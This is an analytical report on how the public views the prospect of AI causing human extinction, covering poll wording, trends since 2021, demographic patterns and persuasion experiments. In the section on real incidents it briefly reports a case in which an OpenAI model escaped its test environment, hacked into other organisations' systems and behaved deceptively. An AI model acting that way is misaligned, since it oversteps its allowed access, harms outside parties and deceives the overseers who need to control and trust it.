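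Rethink Priorities' British survey asked people to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" instead of choosing from a list. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. AI got 9%, just behind natural disasters. Respondents who wrote only "technology" were counted separately, so the AI figure may have missed a few who had AI in mind.

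In 2023, YouGov found that 17% of British people picked AI from a list of possible causes of human extinction, about twice as many as named it without a list. A list does not raise every figure, since only 38% picked climate change from it. Rethink Priorities suggested two explanations for the difference on AI. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it and then find the idea plausible, or they may think of it but be afraid of looking silly.

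The American poll of April 2023 provides some evidence on whether embarrassment leads people to hide a belief that AI will cause extinction. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction by AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents had said they thought so themselves. If people are franker about others' opinions than about their own, a few were hiding their belief. But respondents may instead have overestimated how many others believed it, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which explanation was right.

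### Dates, conditions and percentages

A longer period allows more time for a disaster, so more people should call one likely. The share of Americans who thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely was 9% for the next ten years and 22% for the next fifty. When YouGov asked without giving a date, the share was 44%, and some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. "Moderately likely" is also a stronger answer than "somewhat likely", because respondents who saw only a small chance could choose "slightly likely" instead.

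Adding a condition to the question also raises the figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought such AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That is far more than the 20% who told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was very likely to destroy humanity, but significant harm can fall well short of extinction, and people who expect harm without safeguards may be confident that governments will insist on them.

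Some pollsters ask for a number instead of a word. In an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was about 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. The typical estimate therefore depends on whether one reports the median or the most common answer. If half the population puts the chance at 15% or lower, many people who answer "somewhat likely" in other polls are probably thinking of a chance that would usually be called unlikely.

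A 15% median is harder to interpret than a 15% chance of rain because the public has no track record of predicting human extinction. Weather forecasters have made many predictions with known outcomes, so we can check whether it rains on about 15% of the occasions when they give it a 15% chance. People also handle small probabilities badly. Two respondents who both think extinction very unlikely may write 5% and 0.1%, a fifty-fold difference. Others write 50% when they have no idea. Since no answer can go below zero, careless answers about a rare event mostly push the average upwards.

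### Which changes of wording matter

Some changes of wording make little difference. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were concerned. The question came right after others about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that these had frightened people. YouGov ran a new poll without the earlier questions, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. Ten percent chose that answer, but the share who were concerned was still 46%.

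YouGov also split its second sample into three groups to test a question about pausing some AI development for six months. Support was 57% among those given the question alone, 61% among those also given the warning from the letter, and 60% among those given both the warning and the critics' reply. The added arguments seem to have made little difference. In another survey, YouGov replaced "AI" with "a technology" and found that 41% were concerned about it ending the human race, not far below the figures for AI.

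Other changes had much larger effects. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and got 48%. It suggested that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines, but its own poll had also offered more levels of good and harm to choose from, which left fewer people in the middle. It could not be sure what caused the gap. Because the effect of a phrase is hard to predict, it is safest to compare polls that ask exactly the same question.

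### What has risen since 2021

Comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* One of the longest series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which since 2021 has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

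| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

The 2021 question used slightly different wording, but the jump came later, between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming famous. The overall figure has hardly moved since, even though AI has become far more capable. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern has continued to climb among the young. The share of Americans who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years also rose, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

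Pew's question does not mention extinction. The best series that does is YouGov's, which began in April 2023 with 46% of respondents very or somewhat concerned. That share had dropped to 36% by late 2024, then rose to 37% in March 2025, 43% in June (YouGov, 2025) and 45% in spring 2026. Each of the later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so the rise from 36% to 45% is too large to be chance, but it only returned concern to about its 2023 level. The spring 2026 poll came before the public warnings of September 2026.

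General pessimism about AI has grown more clearly than concern about extinction. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would be bad for society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% the following spring. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. Rethink Priorities, which surveyed about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, also found that worry about AI had increased since 2023, although most people still worried little. Concern about extinction, however, is no higher than it was in 2023. If dislike of AI were the main reason people accept the prediction, both should have risen.

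### Did concern about losing control halve?

Some campaigners say that the Seismic Foundation surveyed over 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, wrote in November 2025 that this concern was holding steady at around 60% in various polls.

Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. A single round of polling can't show a change over two years, so the 67% almost certainly came from an earlier poll by someone else. The two figures can be compared only if that poll used the same question, scale and countries. A pollster who counted "somewhat concerned" one year and left it out the next could report a large fall when nobody had changed their mind. In Verasight's survey, including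 or excluding that answer changes the total by 28 points.

The steady 60% figure has a similar weakness, because it combines polls that asked different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that some polls suggested a decline. YouGov's series on extinction is better evidence, though it concerns a more extreme outcome. It shows concern falling by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024, then recovering. The claim that concern halved is probably wrong, but concern was not steady throughout the period either.

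### Outside the United States

There is less evidence from other countries. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked people to name the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI. The British figure was 9%. Rethink Priorities had a substantially larger sample than the Observatory, and such small differences could easily come from sampling or from how each team sorted the answers.

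Large international surveys mostly ask about AI products. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that 59% of respondents worldwide said in 2025 that such products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said the products made them nervous. Wording affects these surveys too. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that 51% had confidence in AI built for narrow tasks such as translation, but it dropped when people heard "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". Trust also varies by region, from three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa to less than a third in North America and Western Europe. People who trust today's AI could still fear a more powerful kind, but the regional gap is wide enough that American figures on extinction are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

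## Which people believe it, by worldview, religion, personality and trust

A few researchers have studied what else people who think AI may end humanity have in common. If they found that believers were lonelier or more religious than average, that would not show that loneliness or religion caused the belief. Loneliness might make people gloomy about AI, gloom about AI might lead them to see less of their friends, or losing a job might cause both. Most of these researchers also measured something related to the extinction prediction, such as a general dislike of AI, rather than the prediction itself.

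### Five beliefs about the end of the world

One study of this kind is mainly about the apocalypse, and AI comes into it as one threat among several. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, surveyed 1,409 American adults. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people whether the end was near. Billet's team suspected that two people who both expected it soon might react to a warning in opposite ways, depending on how they thought it would come about. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they arrived at a questionnaire that scores each person on five beliefs:

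- how soon the end will come
- how far human beings will cause it
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

The researchers then asked each participant about one randomly chosen category of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these measures included spending 10% of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

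Nearly a third of participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. They rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that they supported more drastic action. People who thought God would cause it were less willing to support such measures.

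The likely reason is that people can prevent a disaster they cause. Someone who believes the end will fulfil a prophecy can take the danger seriously and still see no point in the government paying to avert it. People can believe both that humans will help cause the end and that it will fulfil a prophecy, though. Participants of every religion mostly agreed that humans would play a part, and Muslims scored highest on all five scales.

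People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one would expect, but they were also more supportive of extreme measures, which puzzled the researchers. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the pattern remained after controlling for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Perhaps people who look forward to a transformed world object less than others to measures such as martial law or revolution.

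### How much this says about AI

Participants did not all mean the same thing by "the end of the world". Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a transformation that leads to utopia. Only the first matches a prediction of extinction. Because there were five categories of risk, only about 280 people would have answered about technology, and that category combined AI with disinformation.

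A third of the participants expected the world to end in their lifetime, but the share among all Americans may be different. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people to compare them, which probably gave small religions more weight than they have in the population.

StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were. That is respectable for a survey of attitudes, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Guessing each participant's rating from these beliefs would give a typical error only about 8% smaller than guessing the average every time. StudyFinds contrasts the 15% with a figure of under 6% for political conservatism, but the two aren't comparable because the lower figure is for how well conservatism predicts end-of-world beliefs,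 not views of risk.

People's views of AI could also shape their apocalyptic outlook. Suppose a software engineer becomes convinced by the technical argument that AI will kill everyone by 2035. She would score high on closeness and human causation, and if the researchers asked her about technology, she would call the risk severe. The result would look as if her apocalyptic outlook had shaped her view of AI, when the influence ran the other way. Random assignment does not rule this out, because it determined only which risk people were asked about. Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism and conservatism, and they acknowledge that they cannot establish cause.

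### Religious belief

Belief in a coming apocalypse does not seem to be what mainly divides Americans on whether AI will end humanity. In April 2022 Pew Research Center asked 10,156 Americans whether "we are living in the end times", and 39% said yes (*About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is 'living in the end times'*). The share was 76% among members of historically Black Protestant churches, 63% among evangelicals, 27% among Catholics and 23% among people with no religion. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say yes, but Democrats and liberals are now more worried that AI will end humanity. Comparing whole parties can't rule out a link between the two beliefs within each party.

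Some Christians may have a religious reason to reject the prediction. In Pew's survey, 55% of Americans expected Jesus to return to Earth, though only 10% thought it would definitely or probably happen in their lifetime. Anyone who expects him to return while people are still alive can't consistently expect AI to kill everyone first. They might still accept a prediction that AI will cause great suffering, and 20% of Americans expected conditions on Earth to worsen before the second coming.

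Belief in an afterlife might make extinction easier to contemplate. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016) reports two studies in which firm believers in an immortal soul were less likely than other people to reject an article forecasting humanity's end. In three further studies, thinking about symbolic immortality (living on through something that outlasts you) made believers in the soul more resistant to scientific evidence for the same prediction. This fits terror management theory fairly well, since extinction would take away descendants and nations but not souls. The studies concerned predictions of humanity's end in general, not AI specifically, and the theory's poor record in large replications is a reason not to rely on it.

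Religious people seem warier of AI. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. Participants who were more religious expected worse consequences, though the correlation was weak (0.21), and they were not significantly more afraid of it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who were more religious were more likely to support banning AI systems that can have experiences of their own. That could reflect a view about which beings ought to have minds rather than a prediction of disaster.

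### Loneliness, anxiety and liking technology

Newspapers have treated *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) as evidence on who fears extinction, but its questions were milder than its title. The study recruited 402 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half of them chatted with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before answering. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, quotes two of the statements they rated, neither of which mentions anyone dying: "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most people disagreed with both.

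The researchers also measured personality, loneliness, self-esteem, social competence and affinity for technology, which is roughly how much someone enjoys using and exploring it. Lonelier people and those high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low, were less favourable about AI's large-scale impact. Agreeable people, who tend to be warm and cooperative, were more favourable, as were people who had more affinity for technology or rated their social lives highly.

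These findings are plausible, but they reveal little about people's views on extinction in particular. Anxious people worry about most things, and some people may have little affinity for new technology because they dislike AI. The fieldwork took place in June 2023, before AI systems could do a day's skilled work unaided, so the finding that most people were untroubled is out of date. The links with personality may have changed less.

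Some links between personality and attitudes to AI have not held up well even across similar studies. Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, also found that agreeable people viewed AI more favourably, but *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports that agreeable nursing students viewed it more negatively. Perhaps caring people who are training to look after patients think about machines doing that work. Neuroticism was linked to negative views among the nursing students too, so it is the more dependable of the two traits.

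Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool*, found an even sharper reversal among 472 people in Serbia. Men who scored high on authoritarianism (a preference for order, tradition and obedience) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others) had more negative attitudes to ChatGPT, while women who scored high had more positive ones. Different traits mattered again when the researchers compared smaller German and Serbian samples. A profile of the typical believer based on one country or one sex could therefore be wrong for another.

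### Distrust and the sense that the system is failing

In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, optimism about AI was concentrated among men and better-off people, while women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about its negative effects. Across all respondents, 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. When asked about AI developers, 42% thought they did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. The fieldwork took place in June 2025, more than a year before Anthropic researchers began warning the public about extinction.

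Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the pattern to grievance. Surveys by the communications firm Edelman show that wealthier people trust institutions more, presumably because institutions have served them well, while poorer people are more likely to feel wronged. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as one more part of a system that is making life less stable, and like or dislike it accordingly.

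The evidence for this explanation is indirect because the finding about income comes from Seismic and the finding about trust comes from Edelman, which surveyed different people. Poorer people might worry about AI because they have more reason to fear losing their jobs, regardless of how much they trust institutions. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare people on the same income who differ in trust.

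Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) does not settle the matter either. Respondents placed themselves on fifteen sliders between pairs of opposing statements. The analysts combined sliders that tended to move together into a few indices, and a clustering program sorted respondents with similar scores into twenty groups. The report presents five of these groups as the closest to taking civic action. The analysts picked them because they were more concerned about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and more politically active than average. This is a sensible way to find people to recruit, but it cannot explain their concern, since concern was one of the reasons for choosing them.

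Even if distrust makes people dislike AI, it could lead them either to accept an extinction prediction or to dismiss it as marketing, as many readers did with Hubinger's post. Coelho and colleagues cite earlier work linking distrust of corporations to negative attitudes to AI. Stein and colleagues found that people more prone to conspiracy belief also had more negative attitudes to AI, but a conspiracy theorist could believe either in a plot to build dangerous AI or in a plot to frighten people about it.

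Trust in scientists should also matter if people take their cues from experts, but there is little direct evidence on it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) identifies trust as a key factor in Americans' attitudes to AI, but the concerns it covers are things like a robot recommending cancer treatment, scam calls and job losses. Scientists also disagree about extinction, so trusting them would lead some people to accept the prediction and others to reject it.

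General pessimism may be a simpler explanation. The University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity* argues that people who rate threats to humanity as very high are probably expressing uncertainty and a loss of faith in progress rather than a considered judgment of each threat. This would explain why a quarter of Americans told YouGov that an alien invasion might well wipe out humanity. Pessimism explains change over time less well, since general gloom about AI had grown by spring 2026 but concern about extinction was no higher than in 2023.

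### Sex, age and education

Women were more afraid of the singularity than men in the study by Coelho and colleagues. The difference was modest. If you picked a man and a woman at random, the woman would be more afraid about 63% of the time. Taken together with Seismic's figures, this difference is one of the more consistent patterns, though the Serbian results show that the effect of sex can depend on a person's other characteristics.

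Age is harder to interpret. Young adults were twice as likely as pensioners to worry about extinction in YouGov's 2023 poll. But Coelho and colleagues found that older people felt less positive about the singularity, and Stein and colleagues found that younger people liked AI more. These findings are compatible if young people enjoy the technology and also expect more from it, good and bad. Young people may also be more inclined to believe in catastrophe in general. Billet and colleagues found that older people usually held weaker end-of-world beliefs, except among evangelicals and Muslims, and this pattern isn't specific to AI. Gen Z was also the most pessimistic generation about AI and jobs in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

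Education seems to matter little, though the evidence is thin. Coelho and colleagues found almost no correlation between schooling and fear of the singularity. Working in technology makes little difference either. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and privacy*, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents.

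### Party

American liberals now worry more than conservatives about AI ending humanity, once one of the few subjects on which the two groups agreed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that conservatives were slightly more concerned in 2023, but that liberals were well ahead by September 2026 because their concern had risen and conservatives' had not. A Public First poll for Politico, conducted from 13 to 15 September, found a smaller gap by 2024 presidential vote, according to the breakdown in The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). An Associated Press poll, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, found a larger gap on the environment.

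| Poll | Answer | Liberals, Democrats or Harris voters | Conservatives, Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Public First, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Public First, same poll | At least a moderate risk that it will | 72% | 61% |
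| Public First, same poll | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| Associated Press, September 2026 | Extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment | About two-thirds | About four in ten |

Zaller's theory of elite cues may explain the early agreement. People follow their party's leaders once those leaders disagree, and party leaders had hardly begun to disagree about AI. As late as March 2026, an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that 33% of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI policy and another 24% saw little difference between them. In April, voters in a Fox News poll were almost evenly split on which party would handle AI better. The issue also doesn't fit the usual divisions over business and regulation.

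Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about the environment, so their opinions about AI's effect on it were almost ready-made. They had no comparable earlier disagreement about human extinction.

Leaders had begun to take sides by September 2026. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, proposed banning the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. But Sanders also headlined a Washington event on AI with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right. Conservatives were therefore hearing both messages from their own side, which may be why their concern didn't change, while liberals were hearing mostly the case for restrictions. The theory also predicts that people who follow politics most closely changed their views the most, which pollsters could check by comparing attentive liberals with inattentive ones.

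Trust in the government in power probably adds to the gap. Pew found in 2025 that 54% of Republicans trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, according to IT-Online. People who think the danger is under control have less reason to worry about it. If this trust explains much of the gap, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

Equal shares of Trump and Harris voters, 17%, told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They differed only in the share who saw a significant risk, which was 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. People who are nearly certain may believe it because of something about equally common in both parties, such as an apocalyptic outlook or a deep distrust of technology companies. Some voters in both parties may also have picked the most dramatic answer without much thought.

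## Experiments on what changes people's minds

Surveys can show who believes that AI will end humanity, and experiments can test what convinces them. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. Large random groups should be alike in everything except what they read, so a clear difference in their answers should come from the text. Few such experiments concern AI extinction. Campaigners ran several of them, and some had no comparison group.

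### News headlines and the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest test, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in three experiments in February, May and June 2024. They tested the claim by Gebru and other critics that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which they call the distraction hypothesis. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups saw different content in the same tone.

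Participants then rated existential and present harms on up to three scales: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table below gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four of those would pass the threshold by chance if the headlines had no effect, so the p-values in the table are adjusted for the number of tests.

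| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
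| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably make people worry less about present harms. Most ratings of present harms rose slightly, though only the February increase was clear. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe thought those harms would have less impact, but the larger June experiment did not replicate this. The June results are still consistent with a drop of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which would be too small to matter much.

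This counts against the idea that people have a fixed stock of worry, so that fear of extinction leaves less for bias or misinformation. But critics are also concerned with newspaper space, research budgets and lawmakers' time, which are limited. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move something else off it. Reading five headlines once is also a poor substitute for years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had already been exposed to a year of news about the 2023 extinction statement, which would make the groups more alike.

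Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is also weaker than believing that it will. The February question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and Hoes and Gilardi later recognised that this might mix up likelihood and impact. Someone could read the headlines, decide that AI might be able to end humanity, and still not expect it to. In June, respondents rated existential harms as less likely than present ones but gave both about the same impact. Many of them probably weren't picturing everyone's death, since that would have a far greater impact than the present harms.

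### Arguments and counter-arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls, with about 570 Americans in all, that tested whether arguments change people's p(doom), meaning here the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Participants gave an estimate, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave an estimate again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. On average, estimates rose by only about 1.3%.

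AI Impacts presented one of the eleven arguments, a control, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. How compelling people rate a message therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether it will change their minds.

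Asking people whether they have changed their minds is also a weak measure of persuasion. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. After about three minutes' reading, 79% said they were more concerned, with no significant difference between the texts. Wilson had no control group, and 20 of the participants were friends and family. When AI Impacts asked people for a number before and after, most gave the same number both times.

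Counter-arguments may cancel the small effect of an argument. In AI Impacts' first poll, each argument appeared with counter-arguments. Twenty-one participants lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts cut the counter-arguments from later polls, estimates rose overall. This comparison is rough because participants weren't randomly assigned to the polls, and the first had only 40 people. In YouGov's randomised test, a critics' reply barely changed support for a six-month pause in AI development. But people may have firmer opinions about a pause than about a probability they have just estimated.

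### A book talk at Harvard

The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, where the audience heard both objections and the speaker's answers to them. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper on the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped assess the effect of his own talk.

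About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Participants chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The median answer moved up by one range, but this makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer both times.

People who said they had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, those who had known a moderate amount by 10, and those who had known a great deal by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which could easily be chance. An hour's discussion would plausibly change newcomers' estimates most. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might well decide that they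 hadn't known much before.

The arguments may not explain all of the rise. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after hearing a speaker make the case, and they had no control group with which to measure this effect.

The audience also arrived far more worried than the general public, though some of that gap comes from the wording of the Harvard question, which told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards.

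Experts seem harder to persuade. Field's survey of AI experts included an experiment that assigned each participant one of four readings. One, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, was about the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, vividly described the near future. A *WIRED* article that never mentioned existential risk served as the baseline. Any shift towards concern was too small to be statistically significant. But 111 experts took part, fewer than 30 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

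### Who gives the warning

The Harvard audience may have responded to the argument or to Soares himself. Campaigners often rely on the speaker's standing, pointing out that leading scientists and executives are afraid. In AI Impacts' polls, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. One reader suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. Participants' own estimates had averaged 24% before they read anything, so the experts may have sounded reassuring.

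Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

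Hostility to the companies probably doesn't explain why some conservatives doubted Altman's warning. In Axios's annual poll on corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026 (Axios, 2026). The doubters were therefore probably on the side that thinks better of OpenAI. Someone who admires a company may be slower to believe that its products are dangerous, even when its own chief executive says so. However, the script named three executives together, so the doubts may have been mainly about the other two.

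*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American research group, reports on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV, who said AI must serve the human good, and with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who called it a threat, than with the AI investor Marc Andreessen, who said it may be one of the best things people have ever made. This is weak evidence about whether the messenger matters, because each of them said something different, and few people would disagree with the pope's statement whoever made it.

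AI Impacts, Engagious and the Institute for Family Studies all varied the content of their messages along with the speaker, so it is still unclear how much people respond to the speaker rather than to the argument about AI extinction.

### Real incidents and vivid stories

Between its two rounds of focus groups, Engagious learned the full extent of what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked into other organisations' systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious then replaced the three executives in its script with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped treating talk of future catastrophe as fearmongering.

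Engagious published no scores to support this claim. It had also rewritten other parts of the script, adding an admission that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood. Participants responded by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. These associations accompanied greater concern in the groups, perhaps because participants had just heard about a real case, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues had expected such associations to make a warning sound silly.

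*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an older experiment, from an honours thesis led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a risk from AI, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons. Ward's team wrote the stories with ChatGPT's help in June 2023. Each story had two versions, one following a single victim and the other giving statistics about the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story. It rose slightly more after the single-victim versions, apparently because readers found them more vivid, although one caption in the write-up gives the opposite result.

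The difference was tiny, at 0.06 points on the rating scale, with a margin of error that reaches almost to zero. The experiment also took place before most people had much experience of AI. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story about an imagined future, as the others came from news reports. People can apparently respond to something that has not happened if the story is about a particular person, but it is hard to focus on one person in a story about everyone dying.

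### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers asked their questions within minutes of the treatment. An early exception is the 2016 Slate Star Codex post *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them one of five essays. Four were about the risk from AI, and the fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, was a placebo. Readers' concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and the differences among the four essays were within the margin of error. A month later, about two-thirds of the increase remained.

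Those results probably overstate how persuasive the essays were. Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, only 2,347 took the second, and readers who found the subject dull may have been less likely to return. The participants also followed a blog that took AI risk seriously, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate.

Changes of opinion produced by other means fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with an AI model that tried to persuade them, and 36% to 42% of the change remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to about 14% of its original size and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a related experiment on charitable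 giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

None of those conversations were about extinction, and people hear about AI far more often than about most political issues, so later news could reinforce a warning or contradict it. Still, a single warning that persuades people at first probably loses much of its effect within a few months.

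### Changing minds and moving people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and respondents chose the most and the least compelling, so they typically saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score.

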